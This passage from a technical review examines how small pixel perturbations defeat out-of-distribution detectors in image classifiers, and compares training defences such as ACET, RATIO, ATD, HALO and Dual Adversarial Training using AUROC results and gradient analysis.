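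Fort also attacked CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The score is how well the image matches the closest in-distribution class name minus how well it matches the closest outlier class name. The table shows the AUROC when the attack changes each pixel value of an outlier by at most 1/255.

| Score | No attack | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 94.3% | 27.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 98.0% | 41.3% |
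| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 97.1% | 71.8% |
| CLIP | 94.7% | below 10% |

In one of Fort's examples, a barely visible change to a picture of an aeroplane, an outlier here, reduced its Mahalanobis distance from about 2,800 to about 600. Typical in-distribution images were at about 1,000, so the altered aeroplane looked more typical of the training data than most test images from the training classes did.

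The attack was weak, with 30 steps of fixed size on 128 images, so the ranking of the scores is unreliable. The relative Mahalanobis score could be more robust than the others, or it could be harder to optimise in 30 steps. Its advantage also shrank when the outliers were house numbers. It fell from 97.2% to 43.2%, while the ordinary Mahalanobis score fell from 99.4% to 34.5%.

Fort's figures come from models that are several years old and may not apply to every later one. They show that a model can be excellent at detecting unperturbed out-of-distribution images, even on a hard pair of datasets, and still have almost no resistance to a one-step change in pixel values.

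### What outlier exposure leaves open

The failure of outlier exposure is the most surprising of these results, because the method successfully trains the network to be unsure about outliers. In Augustin and colleagues' experiments, it cut average confidence from 62.0% to 31.9% on test outliers from datasets the network had never seen.

But the outlier exposure loss depends only on the network's output at the sampled images. Suppose two networks give the same probabilities on every training outlier, but around each outlier the first network's confidence stays flat while the second's climbs to 99% within an L2 distance of 0.5. Both networks have the same loss, so minimizing it does not favor the flat one.

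Training on more outliers doesn't obviously help, since even 80 million images are sparse in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Two images of independent uniform noise typically lie about $\sqrt{3072/6} \approx 22.6$ apart, so balls of radius 1.0 around them rarely overlap. A network can learn to assign low confidence to house numbers in general without learning anything about the direction in which an attacker will perturb one.

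Ordinary tests miss the problem because, although a new image of a house number differs from the training outliers in many ways, nobody chose those differences to raise the detector's score.

### How far an attacker has to go

The size of the perturbation an attacker needs depends on two quantities, the gap to close and the steepness of the score. Let $g = \nabla S(x)$ be the gradient of the detection score at an outlier $x$. For a small change $\delta$,

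$$S(x+\delta) \;\approx\; S(x) + g\cdot\delta .$$

The dot product $g\cdot\delta$ is at most $\|g\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2$, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and it reaches that value when $\delta$ points along the gradient. So the best L2 attack of radius $\epsilon$ raises the score by about

$$\epsilon\,\|g\|_2, \qquad\text{and closing a gap } \Delta \text{ takes a radius of about}\qquad \epsilon \approx \frac{\Delta}{\|g\|_2}.$$

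Suppose an outlier's score is 10 below the threshold and the gradient has an L2 norm of 20. The attacker then needs a radius of about 10/20 = 0.5.

Such a small change can move the score by 10 because each of the 3,072 pixel values contributes a little. If the gradient is equally strong in every value, each partial derivative has size 20/√3,072, or about 0.36. A change of length 0.5 along the gradient moves each value by 0.5/√3,072, or about 0.009, which is a little over two steps on the 0-to-255 scale. Each value then adds about 0.0033 to the score, for a total of 10 across all 3,072 values.

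A random change of the same length has almost no effect on the score, because some of the changed values push it up, others push it down, and most of the effect cancels. In $d$ dimensions, the typical effect of a random change is smaller than that of the best change by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, here 55.4. In the example, random noise of length 0.5 would typically move the score by about 0.18, compared with 10 for the best change. A developer who checks a detector by adding mild random noise to outliers could therefore miss the problem.

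In an L-infinity attack, the attacker moves every value by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction helps, so the gain is $\epsilon\,\|g\|_1$, where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute partial derivatives. With the evenly spread gradient above, this sum is 55.4 × 20, or about 1,109, so an L-infinity budget of about 0.009 closes the same gap of 10. Changing the norm therefore doesn't protect the detectors, because both attacks exploit the same steepness and the norm mainly affects how the attacker spreads the change.

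Two further experiments by Fort fit this account. In one, Fort attacked CIFAR images at their original resolution. The Vision Transformer takes images of 384 × 384 pixels, so a 32 × 32 CIFAR image has to be enlarged first, and the attacks above altered the enlarged image. When Fort altered the small image before enlarging it, with the same limit of 1/255 per value, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC fell from 98.0% to 93.1%. Altering the enlarged image had lowered it to 41.3%.

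Enlarging turns each original pixel into a block of roughly 12 × 12 pixels, and an attacker who works on the small image has to move all 144 more or less together. If half of them would raise the score by going up and half by going down, moving them together gains nothing, while an attacker who controls the large image can move each pixel in the direction that raises the score. Both tests use the same network and differ only in how freely the attacker can change the pixels. An evaluator therefore has to state the attack's resolution as well as its radius. The small-image test used only 32 outliers, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance.

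The other experiment averaged the scores of two networks. Attacked separately, the two Mahalanobis detectors fell to 56.1% and 54.9%, while the detector that averaged their scores fell to 68.7%. The gradient of an averaged score is the average of the two gradients. If those gradients have equal length but point in different directions, their average is shorter than either. For example, two perpendicular gradients of norm 20 average to one of norm 14.1, which increases the radius in the earlier example from 0.5 to 0.71. That improvement would be modest, like the one Fort found. Fort did not measure gradient norms, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

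### Where the linear account stops holding

The formula $\Delta/\|g\|_2$ uses the slope at the starting point only. The exact gain depends on the slope along the whole path:

$$S(x+\delta) - S(x) \;=\; \int_0^1 \nabla S(x+t\delta)\cdot\delta \;dt .$$

In a network built from ReLUs (units that pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero), every logit is piecewise linear in the pixels, meaning that the image space divides into a finite number of regions and the logit is linear within each. For a score that is itself a logit, the linear approximation is exact until the perturbation crosses into a neighbouring region, where the slope changes abruptly. Softmax confidence and energy also curve within each region.

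Such changes can make the formula's estimate too small or too large. With the earlier gap of 10 and slope of 20, the formula gives a radius of 0.5. If the slope drops to 5 after a distance of 0.2, the attacker has gained 4 by then and needs another 1.2 to gain the remaining 6, so the true radius along this path is 1.4. An overestimate is more dangerous. If the slope starts at 2 but rises to 40 after a distance of 0.1, the formula predicts a radius of 5, but the attacker closes the same gap within about 0.35.

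PGD copes with this by recomputing the gradient at every step, but it needs useful gradients at the start, and these may be exactly zero. Meinke and colleagues warn that zero gradients are more likely around outliers than around in-distribution images, because training often aims to make the output flat around outliers. They therefore start their attacks from several different points.

Outlier exposure itself can produce a zero gradient without producing robustness. Consider a classifier with two classes whose logits differ by $m(x)$. The cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, which outlier exposure minimises, equals

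$$\log\!\big(2\cosh(m(x)/2)\big).$$

At an outlier that the network has fitted perfectly, $m = 0$, the output is 50–50, and the gradient of this quantity is zero. The logit difference can still be steep there. If its gradient has norm 20, it reaches 4.6 at a distance of 0.23, where the classifier is 99% confident. The linear account would wrongly predict that no radius is large enough, because the loss is flat at the outlier but not around it.

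The attacker also cannot make a black pixel darker or a white pixel brighter, so the true first-order gain is somewhat smaller than $\epsilon\,\|g\|_2$ for images with many pure black or white pixels.

A small gradient at one point therefore doesn't guarantee robustness, because the slope may be steeper elsewhere in the ball, although a steep gradient is still a warning sign. A guarantee requires a bound on the gradient throughout the ball. If the gradient norm is at most $L$ everywhere within $\epsilon$ of the outlier, no attack of that radius can change the detector's score by more than $L\epsilon$.

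The integral also lets us interpret the measured collapse without assuming linearity. If an attack of length at most 1.0 raises an outlier's score across a gap $\Delta$, the score's average slope along the straight line to the attacked image must be at least $\Delta$ per unit of distance. The plain classifier was this steep around nearly all the photographs that Augustin and colleagues tested. For uniform noise, the gap may be wider, the score may be flatter, or the attack may have failed, and we can't distinguish between these explanations from the AUROC alone.

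### Overconfidence far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that ReLU classifiers make predictions with almost full confidence far away from all training data. Their argument, which Meinke and colleagues restate, relies on the same piecewise linearity but concerns a different failure.

Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing factor $\beta$. There are only finitely many linear regions, so the ray eventually enters one that extends to infinity and never leaves it. From then on, the logits are

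$$f(\beta x) = \beta V x + c$$

for a fixed matrix $V$ and vector $c$. Unless two classes tie for the largest entry of $Vx$, the leading logit pulls away from the others in proportion to $\beta$, and the softmax confidence tends to 1. With two classes whose logits differ by $0.5\beta$, the confidence is 62% at $\beta = 1$, 99.3% at $\beta = 10$ and 99.995% at $\beta = 20$.

This theorem describes what happens as an input moves off to infinity, so it does not explain the collapse under small perturbations. Valid images can't move that far. Multiplying a pixel value of 0.5 by anything above 2 takes it out of range, and no two valid CIFAR images are more than 55.4 apart in L2 distance. The attacks above stay within 1.0 of a real image. The theorem also covers almost any direction, while a small attack depends on finding an effective one.

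An earlier method, CCU, adds estimates of data density to the classifier's output, which provably lowers its confidence far from the training data. According to Meinke and colleagues, it does no better than outlier exposure on closer outliers. It also offers no useful guarantee against small perturbations of ordinary images.

A detector with low confidence on ordinary outliers can still become overconfident far from the data. Meinke and colleagues started from CIFAR-100 images and moved outwards in 100 random directions, tracking the confidence of several CIFAR-10 models. Even models with low confidence on the original images approached full confidence far away. Only GOOD and ProoD, the two detectors with proofs about small perturbations, kept their confidence low, and only ProoD has a proof that its confidence cannot approach 1 in this way. A detector can fail near the data, far from it,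 or both, so each failure needs its own test.

### When the attack targets the classifier

Many current detectors are *post-hoc*, meaning that they compute a score from an existing classifier without retraining it. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) reports the broadest robustness test of such detectors among the studies discussed here. It covers 16 of them, including softmax confidence, energy, ODIN and Mahalanobis distance. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues altered in-distribution images so that the classifier mislabelled them, then checked whether the detector flagged the altered images as out-of-distribution. These attacks targeted the classifier, so the results do not directly measure how well the detectors withstand attacks aimed at them.

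They judged all 16 detectors inadequate. On a standard ImageNet classifier, PGD with an L-infinity budget of 4/255 changed the label of 99.97% of attacked images. Against this attack, 12 of the 16 detectors had an AUROC below 10%, which means they usually scored altered images as more in-distribution than unaltered ones. Two detectors based on Mahalanobis distance reached 95.2% and 99.95%.

The low figures follow from what the attack maximises. Let $y$ be the correct class. The gradient of the classification loss is

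$$\sum_k p_k \nabla f_k - \nabla f_y .$$

Once some wrong class $m$ dominates, the loss gradient is close to $\nabla f_m - \nabla f_y$, so further steps raise the wrong logit and lower the correct one. The classifier's confidence in the wrong class becomes very high, and most detection scores rise with it. DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change that alters the label, stops near the boundary between two classes, where confidence is moderate. Against DeepFool, the AUROCs on the same classifier were all between 49% and 66%. The Mahalanobis detector that scored 99.95% against PGD scored 49.2% against DeepFool. None of these attacks used the detector's own score.

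Researchers also disagree about how a detector should respond to such an image, as they do for inlier attacks. Chen and colleagues tested nine detectors on CIFAR-10 images that PGD had altered, with a budget of 1/255, to fool the classifier. At a threshold that flags 5% of unaltered images, the detectors flagged between 4% and 13% of the altered ones. Chen and colleagues consider this correct because they count the altered images as in-distribution, whereas Lorenz and colleagues would count it as a failure to detect an attack.

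The outlier attack differs in its starting image, its objective and its correct answer, so a good result in one test does not imply a good result in the other. The two best detectors against PGD in Lorenz and colleagues' ImageNet test are based on Mahalanobis distance, a score that fell from 98.0% to 41.3% when Fort attacked it directly on a different network. Lorenz and colleagues list a later, more demanding stage of evaluation in which attacks make outliers pass as in-distribution.

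## Training detectors on perturbed outliers

The outlier exposure loss depends only on the network's output at the training outliers, so it does nothing to limit the output at nearby images. Adversarial Confidence Enhanced Training (ACET) replaces each outlier with the worst image in the ball around it. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proposed it in 2019, in the same paper as their theorem on overconfidence far from the data. Write $\ell_{\text{unif}}(x)$ for the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the network's output at $x$, which outlier exposure minimises on its training outliers. In the version that Augustin and colleagues use, the ACET loss is

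$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[\max_{\|z-x'\|_2\le\epsilon_o}\ell_{\text{unif}}(z)\Big].$$

The first term is the usual classification loss on unaltered labelled images. The second is the outlier exposure loss, maximised over perturbations of each outlier within radius $\epsilon_o$. When $\epsilon_o = 0$, it reduces to plain outlier exposure. The weight $\lambda$ reflects how many outliers the designer expects per in-distribution input in deployment.

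Taking the maximum loss over the ball distinguishes the two networks in the earlier example, which make the same predictions on every training outlier although only one keeps its confidence low nearby. If both give each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 on the outliers, the outlier exposure loss there is $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ for both. The maximum loss over the ball is still 2.30 for the network whose predictions stay uniform throughout it, but at least 6.12 for the one that reaches 99% confidence inside it.

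Training approximates the maximum with PGD. Each training step takes 128 labelled images and 128 outliers, runs PGD from the outliers against the current network, and updates the weights using the loss at the perturbed outliers. The attack has to start again at every step because the weights have changed.

### Perturbing the labelled images too

RATIO (Robustness via Adversarial Training on In- and Out-distribution) also puts a maximum inside the first term:

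$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\Big[\max_{\|z-x\|_2\le\epsilon_i}-\log p_y(z)\Big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[\max_{\|z-x'\|_2\le\epsilon_o}\ell_{\text{unif}}(z)\Big].$$

The new first term on its own is standard adversarial training, the usual defence for classifiers. It trains the network to give the correct label everywhere within $\epsilon_i$ of a labelled image. For CIFAR-10, Augustin and colleagues use a radius of 1.0 around outliers and 0.25 or 0.5 around labelled images. The table shows their results in per cent, with AUROC averaged over the same six outlier sets. The last column is the AUROC after an attack on the outliers at an L2 radius of 1.0.

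| Training | $\epsilon_i$ | $\epsilon_o$ | Accuracy | AUROC | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 0 | 0 | 96.4 | 96.5 | 8.7 |
| Adversarial training | 0.25 | no outliers | 94.0 | 92.7 | 42.0 |
| Adversarial training | 0.5 | no outliers | 90.8 | 88.9 | 57.4 |
| ACET | 0 | 1.0 | 94.1 | 94.7 | 81.9 |
| RATIO | 0.25 | 1.0 | 93.5 | 95.0 | 84.3 |
| RATIO | 0.5 | 1.0 | 91.1 | 95.6 | 83.6 |

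Without uniform noise, ACET still averages 78.2% under attack and RATIO with the smaller radius averages 81.2%, so these averages do not depend on the noise as the result for outlier exposure does. The hardest outliers are CIFAR-100 images, on which ACET scores 69.9% under attack and RATIO about 72%.

The table probably overstates the benefit of perturbing outliers rather than labelled images, because the training radii differ. ACET trained at the test radius of 1.0, while adversarial training used at most 0.5. Increasing the adversarial training radius from 0.25 to 0.5 raised the attacked AUROC by 15 points, so a larger radius might raise it further. But that increase also lowered accuracy from 94.0% to 90.8%, whereas ACET reached an attacked AUROC of 81.9% with an accuracy of 94.1%.

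RATIO's small lead over ACET is also hard to interpret, because Augustin and colleagues trained ACET on a smaller network. RATIO was again slightly ahead on two other datasets, where the networks matched. For detectors trained on house numbers, the AUROC under attack was 97.5% for RATIO and 96.0% for ACET. On the ImageNet subset, at a radius of 7.0, it was about 94% for RATIO and 91.5% for ACET.

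They used the smaller network because ACET is difficult to train. A 20-step attack was often too weak to get near the maximum, and the network gradually became less robust, so they raised the number of steps to 40 during training. Even then, the larger network repeatedly ended up with a confidence of about 10% on CIFAR-10 test images, no better than giving all ten classes equal probability. On CIFAR-100, neither network produced a usable ACET model. RATIO trained without these problems, although it uses the same outlier term.

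If the training attack is weak, the measured loss can fall simply because the gradients no longer help the attack, without the network becoming robust. Stronger attacks later broke published ACET models.

### Why robust classification is not enough

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to keep labelling a cat "cat" under small changes, but its loss has no term for the output around outliers, such as images of house numbers. Lyons Keenan and colleagues illustrate the consequence with points in a plane. Two squares contain the two in-distribution classes, and two more, at the upper left and lower right, contain outliers. Each square is three units wide, and the attacker can move each coordinate by up to 1.5. The nearest outlier square lies four units to the left of the first class. Even if points from both squares move towards each other by 1.5, a gap of one unit remains, so a perfectly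 robust detector is possible.

They trained a small network on these points in four ways, always including the outlier exposure loss:

1. With no perturbations, the network classified and detected every unaltered point correctly, but attacks could push points across both the class boundary and the detection boundary.
2. With perturbed class points, every point the attacker could reach from a class square got the correct label. Some points reachable from the outlier squares still passed as in-distribution.
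3. With perturbed outliers, the network resisted attacks on outliers but not attacks on class points.
4. With both kinds of perturbation, no reachable point crossed either boundary.

The second case corresponds to adversarial training, which protects the wrong region for an outlier attack.

In image classifiers, training for robust classification can also make outlier detection more robust, and vice versa. Adversarial training raised the attacked AUROC from 1.6% to 57.4% without using any outliers. ACET raised accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, at an L2 radius of 0.5, from 0.0% to 52.3% without perturbing any labelled images. Augustin and colleagues suggest that training around outliers stops irrelevant features from changing the confidence, and that this carries over to in-distribution images. The same weights process both kinds of image, so flattening the output around one kind can also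 flatten it around the other.

This transfer has limits. On the ImageNet subset, ACET had an attacked AUROC of 91.5%, but at a radius of 3.5 it classified only 6.2% of attacked in-distribution images correctly.

### ALOE, ATOM and a binary energy model

ALOE perturbs both labelled images and outliers. Its loss is the RATIO loss with L-infinity balls in place of L2 balls. Chen and colleagues, who proposed ALOE, originally used a small budget of 1/255 on CIFAR-10.

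ATOM adds an extra class, $K+1$, to the classifier for all out-of-distribution inputs, and flags an input when the probability of this class is high. During training, an attack perturbs a subset of the outliers to push them towards the detection boundary, and the network learns to keep them in the extra class. ATOM does not perturb the labelled images, so it has no defence against inlier attacks.

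The binary energy model of Yin, Li and Rohde (2022) has no classes at all. It learns a single score $S$ that separates unaltered training images from perturbed outliers, with the loss

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log\sigma(S(x))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\big[-\log\big(1-\sigma(S(z))\big)\big],$$

where $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns the score into a probability and $z$ is the image that PGD reaches from $x'$ by raising $S$.

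If the attack and the network were both perfect, $\sigma(S)$ would be 1/2 on every in-distribution image and at most 1/2 everywhere else. The attack would end at images that the network cannot distinguish from training images, so the network could do no better than an even guess. The score would show which images can occur in the training distribution, but not how common they are. Yin and colleagues, who later built on this model, describe its worst-case detection as strong and similar to RATIO's.

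### The re-evaluation at 8/255

Azizmalayeri and colleagues suspected that earlier defences looked robust because their developers had tested them with small budgets or attacks on the wrong target. They retested them with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and a PGD attack on the detection score itself. They covered 26 combinations: two versions of OpenGAN, which is trained partly on synthetic outliers, and six classifiers with four detection scores each. They averaged the results over eight outlier sets.

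The table shows CIFAR-10 results (in per cent) for the six classifiers, using softmax confidence as the score. HAT (Helper-based Adversarial Training) is a variant of adversarial training that loses less accuracy. AOE perturbs labelled images but trains on unaltered outliers, so it differs from ALOE only in the outlier term.

| Method | No attack | Inliers attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
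|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, undefended | 97.5 | 44.8 | 17.2 | 0.2 |
| Adversarial training | 73.5 | 46.2 | 44.2 | 17.4 |
| HAT | 77.0 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 32.5 |
| OSAD | 69.8 | 41.1 | 40.7 | 15.4 |
| AOE | 78.0 | 54.4 | 52.7 | 28.5 |
| ALOE | 84.3 | 66.4 | 53.8 | 28.7 |

When the attacker altered both inliers and outliers, all 26 combinations scored below 50% on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The best CIFAR-10 result was 41.5%, for HAT with OpenMax, a score that recalibrates the logits class by class.

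The finding that earlier defences are worse than chance depends heavily on this choice of attack. When only the outliers were attacked, several defences stayed above 50%, and HAT with OpenMax reached 64.8%. At half the budget, seven of the 26 combinations stayed above 50% on CIFAR-10 even when both inliers and outliers were attacked. Azizmalayeri and colleagues themselves write in an appendix that attacking only one of the two is the more reasonable test in practice. The retest still shows that none of these defences was close to solving the problem.

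The true worst case may be even lower, because they attacked the earlier methods with only ten PGD steps and one random start, and checked only for HAT and OSAD that ten steps were enough. The undefended Vision Transformer still scored 49.5% with Mahalanobis distance when they attacked its outliers. That is suspiciously high, since Fort brought a similar detector down to 41.3% with 30 steps and an eighth of the perturbation budget, though on a harder pair of datasets.

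### A discriminator on robust features

Azizmalayeri and colleagues then proposed their own detector, the Adversarially Trained Discriminator (ATD). It consists of three networks. A classifier already trained with HAT supplies internal features $h(x)$. A discriminator $D$ reads these features and outputs a number near 1 for in-distribution inputs and near 0 for outliers. A generator $G$ turns random noise $n$ into synthetic outlier features and learns to fool the discriminator. The discriminator maximises

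$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log\min_{z} D(h(z))\Big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[\log\big(1-\max_{z'} D(h(z'))\big)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{n}\Big[\log\big(1-D(G(n))\big)\Big],$$

where $z$ and $z'$ range over the balls around an in-distribution image $x$ and an outlier $x'$. The generator tries to minimise the same quantity, which affects only the last term.

ATD's generator is meant to cover kinds of outlier that the real outlier set lacks. It produces features instead of whole images because features have fewer dimensions and are easier to imitate. ATD doesn't perturb the synthetic features, since the generator already makes them to fool the discriminator.

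On CIFAR-10, ATD had an AUROC of 94.3% without an attack, 86.2% when only the outliers were attacked, and 69.3% when both the outliers and the in-distribution inputs were attacked, all well above the earlier defences. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 87.7%, 73.9% and 55.3%. Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran the attack on ATD for 100 steps instead of ten, so a weaker attack does not explain its lead.

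Most of this robustness depends on the classifier's features. Replacing the HAT classifier with an ordinary one lowered the AUROC under outlier attack from 86.2% to 14.7%. Keeping the HAT features but training the discriminator without perturbations lowered it only to 72.0%. These variants do not isolate the generator's contribution.

### HALO and the value of extra data

HALO, the method of Lyons Keenan and colleagues, returns to a single classifier but changes how the loss treats perturbed images. ALOE and RATIO ask for the right output at the worst point in the ball. HALO asks for the right output at the unaltered image and separately penalises any change in the output within the ball. For outliers, its loss is

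$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x')\,\|\,u\big) + \beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x')\,\|\,p(x'+\delta)\big),$$

where $p(x')$ is the vector of class probabilities, $u$ is the uniform distribution, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

The loss for labelled images has the same form, with the usual classification loss as its first term. This way of splitting the loss comes from TRADES, a method for training robust classifiers. A larger $\beta$ favours robustness over performance on unaltered images.

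HALO also takes a "helper" term from HAT. It moves a labelled image twice as far as the attack did and trains the network to give this image the label that an ordinary classifier gives at the original attack distance. This is meant to discourage the network from keeping its output constant far beyond the intended budget, because doing so lowers accuracy.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues retrained earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and attacked them using 40 steps and a perturbation size of 8/255. The table shows their results averaged over six outlier sets.

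| Method | No attack | Inliers attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 96.6 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| ATOM | 96.7 | 9.5 | 64.6 | 0.5 |
| TRADES | 72.0 | 57.6 | 60.5 | 46.1 |
| ALOE | 76.5 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 35.9 |
| ATD | 88.0 | 66.1 | 72.3 | 48.9 |
| HALO | 91.1 | 77.8 | 79.6 | 61.8 |

ATOM's 64.6% is probably too high, because stronger attacks later broke published ATOM models.

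HALO's lead over ATD under outlier attack depends largely on the training data. The original ATD used a feature extractor trained on a large extra set of automatically labelled images. Lyons Keenan and colleagues withheld these images from every method in the main comparison, which is fair but puts ATD at a disadvantage relative to its published form. When they gave both methods the extra images and trained for longer, HALO averaged 80.1% under outlier attack and ATD 79.8%. ATD's average is raised by its 99% score on handwritten digits. Excluding the digits, HALO averages 79.0% and ATD 75.9%.

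ALOE's result is more puzzling because it trains on perturbed outliers, yet under outlier attack it does no better than TRADES, which trains on no outliers. In the earlier comparison by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, perturbing the outliers also helped little, raising AUROC under attack from 52.7% for AOE to 53.8% for ALOE on CIFAR-10 and making almost no difference on CIFAR-100. However, Augustin and colleagues found a gain of 26 points from adding a nearly identical term to adversarial training.

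The larger budget may explain the difference. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 1.74, compared with the radius of 1.0 in RATIO's tests, so it is harder to keep confidence low throughout the ball. The studies also used different outlier sets and networks, and no experiment separates these causes. HALO's much better result with perturbations of the same size suggests that the form of the loss matters too.

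### Two methods that do not rely on large outlier sets

In *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Chang and Chen (2025) consider it impractical to require a large outlier set, as methods such as ATD do. Their method perturbs only labelled images. It maps images into two curved spaces, a sphere and a hyperbolic space, where images of the same class form tight clusters and outliers should fall outside the clusters.

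They argue that adversarial training makes the loss change sharply with the weights, which prevents the clusters from forming properly. To counter this, they use sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss.

Li and colleagues report an average AUROC 7.5 points above ATD on CIFAR-10 and 10.2 points above it on CIFAR-100. Average FPR95 was 14.9 and 17.7 points lower, respectively. These averages cover five different attacks and one condition with no attack, so the gain in worst-case AUROC could differ considerably.

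AROS (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2025) passes the network's features through a dynamical system trained, using Lyapunov's theory of stability, to return features near a resting point to that point. The effect of a small perturbation should then die out. This works only if a small change in the pixels leaves the features close enough to the resting point to return, which stability of the dynamical system alone does not guarantee.

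### Dual Adversarial Training

Dual Adversarial Training (DAT; Yin et al., ICLR 2026) combines adversarial training on labelled images with the loss of the binary energy model, using the energy score as $S$. It is mainly meant to generate realistic images with a robust classifier, so its attack on outliers has no radius limit. On CIFAR-10, the attack takes up to 40 steps of length 0.1, so it can move an outlier by as much as 4.0 and make it resemble a training image.

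The table shows the CIFAR-10 results, with AUROC in per cent before and after an attack on outliers at an L2 radius of 1.0. All three methods use softmax confidence as the score.

| Outliers | Adversarial training | DAT | RATIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 87.6 → 63.6 | 87.1 → 64.8 | 91.6 → 75.2 |
| House numbers | 96.3 → 83.1 | 96.1 → 83.3 | 98.4 → 91.3 |
| Uniform noise | 85.0 → 79.0 | 89.2 → 82.6 | 100.0 → 100.0 |

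RATIO detects outliers better than DAT on all three sets, and DAT is barely better than adversarial training except on noise. Yin and colleagues tried DAT with RATIO's stronger image augmentation, but this did not close the gap, and they conclude that the training objective is the cause. RATIO directly penalises confidence near outliers, while DAT learns an energy function for generating images.

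Switching to the energy score, which DAT trains directly, does not solve the problem. It raises the AUROC under attack on uniform noise to 99.8% but lowers it on house numbers from 83.3% to 60.5%.

On CIFAR-100, DAT appears to overtake RATIO. The next table adds results from the original RATIO paper for the version with a radius of 0.25 around labelled images.

| Outliers | RATIO, original paper | RATIO, retested | Adversarial training, retested | DAT |
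|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.2 → 28.9 | 73.2 → 38.0 | 74.3 → 40.9 | 70.3 → 51.5 |
| House numbers | 84.5 → 42.6 | 84.4 → 43.6 | 87.0 → 48.6 | 82.7 → 58.2 |
| Uniform noise | 99.6 → 97.5 | 77.7 → 58.8 | 78.6 → 50.5 | 40.2 → 22.8 |

On uniform noise, RATIO's score under attack is 58.8%, compared with 97.5% in its own paper. On the other two sets, it is slightly higher than in the paper.

Augustin and colleagues used a ResNet-50 and attacked it with the self-adjusting version of PGD. Yin and colleagues used a wider network and an attack that maximises the cross-entropy to uniform, which doesn't always raise confidence. These differences may explain why adversarial training also does better in the retest. With CIFAR-10 images as outliers, its AUROC under attack was 27.3% in the original paper and 40.9% in the retest.

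Even without an attack, the AUROC on uniform noise falls from 99.6% to 77.7%. This accounts for most of the drop, so the attack cannot explain it, and the cause must lie in the model or its training. The retested RATIO model behaves much like a model with plain adversarial training, and their AUROCs differ by no more than three points on all three unattacked sets.

The model's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, also suggests a problem. Outlier training makes a network underconfident on in-distribution images, and Augustin and colleagues measured an error of 23% to 24% for RATIO on CIFAR-100 before correcting for this. The retested model's error was only 4.5%. On CIFAR-10, where RATIO did well in the retest, the error was 19.4%.

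The most likely explanation is that the outlier term had little effect on the training of the retested CIFAR-100 model, although Yin and colleagues do not describe that training in enough detail to confirm this. DAT's lead on CIFAR-100 is therefore weak evidence that its objective trains a better detector than RATIO's. Even without an attack, DAT also ranks uniform noise above CIFAR-100 images more often than not.

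### Costs

Perturbing labelled images causes most of the loss in accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a plain classifier reaches 81.5%. Adversarial training alone lowers this to 75.8% or 70.6%, depending on the radius, and RATIO lowers it to 74.4% or 69.2%. ACET, which leaves labelled images unaltered, loses about two points on CIFAR-10 and nothing on house numbers.

Training on perturbed outliers can also worsen ordinary detection. In the comparison by Lyons Keenan and colleagues, HALO's AUROC without an attack is 5.5 points below that of outlier exposure. For RATIO, the drop is about one point on CIFAR-10 and five on CIFAR-100.

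Most of the extra computation comes from the attacks during training. For each image, Yin and colleagues count two units of work per PGD step and three per weight update. By this count, outlier exposure takes six units for one labelled image and one outlier. RATIO on CIFAR-10 runs seven PGD steps on the labelled image and between 20 and 40 on the outlier, which takes 60 to 100 units in total, or 10 to 17 times as much as outlier exposure. DAT requires 1.4 to 1.6 times as much computation as adversarial training on the CIFAR datasets. Once trained, all these classifiers still need only one pass per image.

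The dependence on the outlier set is harder to quantify. The clearest example is Augustin and colleagues' house-number detectors, which were trained with natural photographs as outliers. Under attack, ACET had an AUROC of 99.8% on all four sets of photographs but only 76.8% on smoothed noise, while RATIO had nearly 100% on photographs and about 86% on smoothed noise. Smoothed noise is also somewhat harder for these detectors without an attack, so its distance from the training outliers may not be the only reason for the lower scores. Still, a test on photographs alone would have made both detectors look almost perfectly robust.

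## Obfuscated gradients in out-of-distribution detectors

Suppose PGD fails to raise an outlier's score to the threshold $\tau$. Let $A$ be the highest score the attack found and $M$ the highest score anywhere in the ball around the outlier. The evaluator knows $A$ but not $M$. If $M < \tau$, no perturbation within the budget fools the detector, so it is robust at this outlier. If $A < \tau \le M$, some perturbation within the budget fools the detector, but the attack missed it. The detector has obfuscated gradients if this happened because the gradients were missing, random or too small to guide the attack. An attack can also fail for other reasons, such as stopping too early.

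Robustness depends only on the score's values inside the ball, whereas obfuscation depends on the gradients used during the attack. The gradient at the starting image can therefore be zero both for an ideal detector, whose score stays low throughout the ball, and for a useless one, whose score rises sharply farther from the image but still inside the ball.

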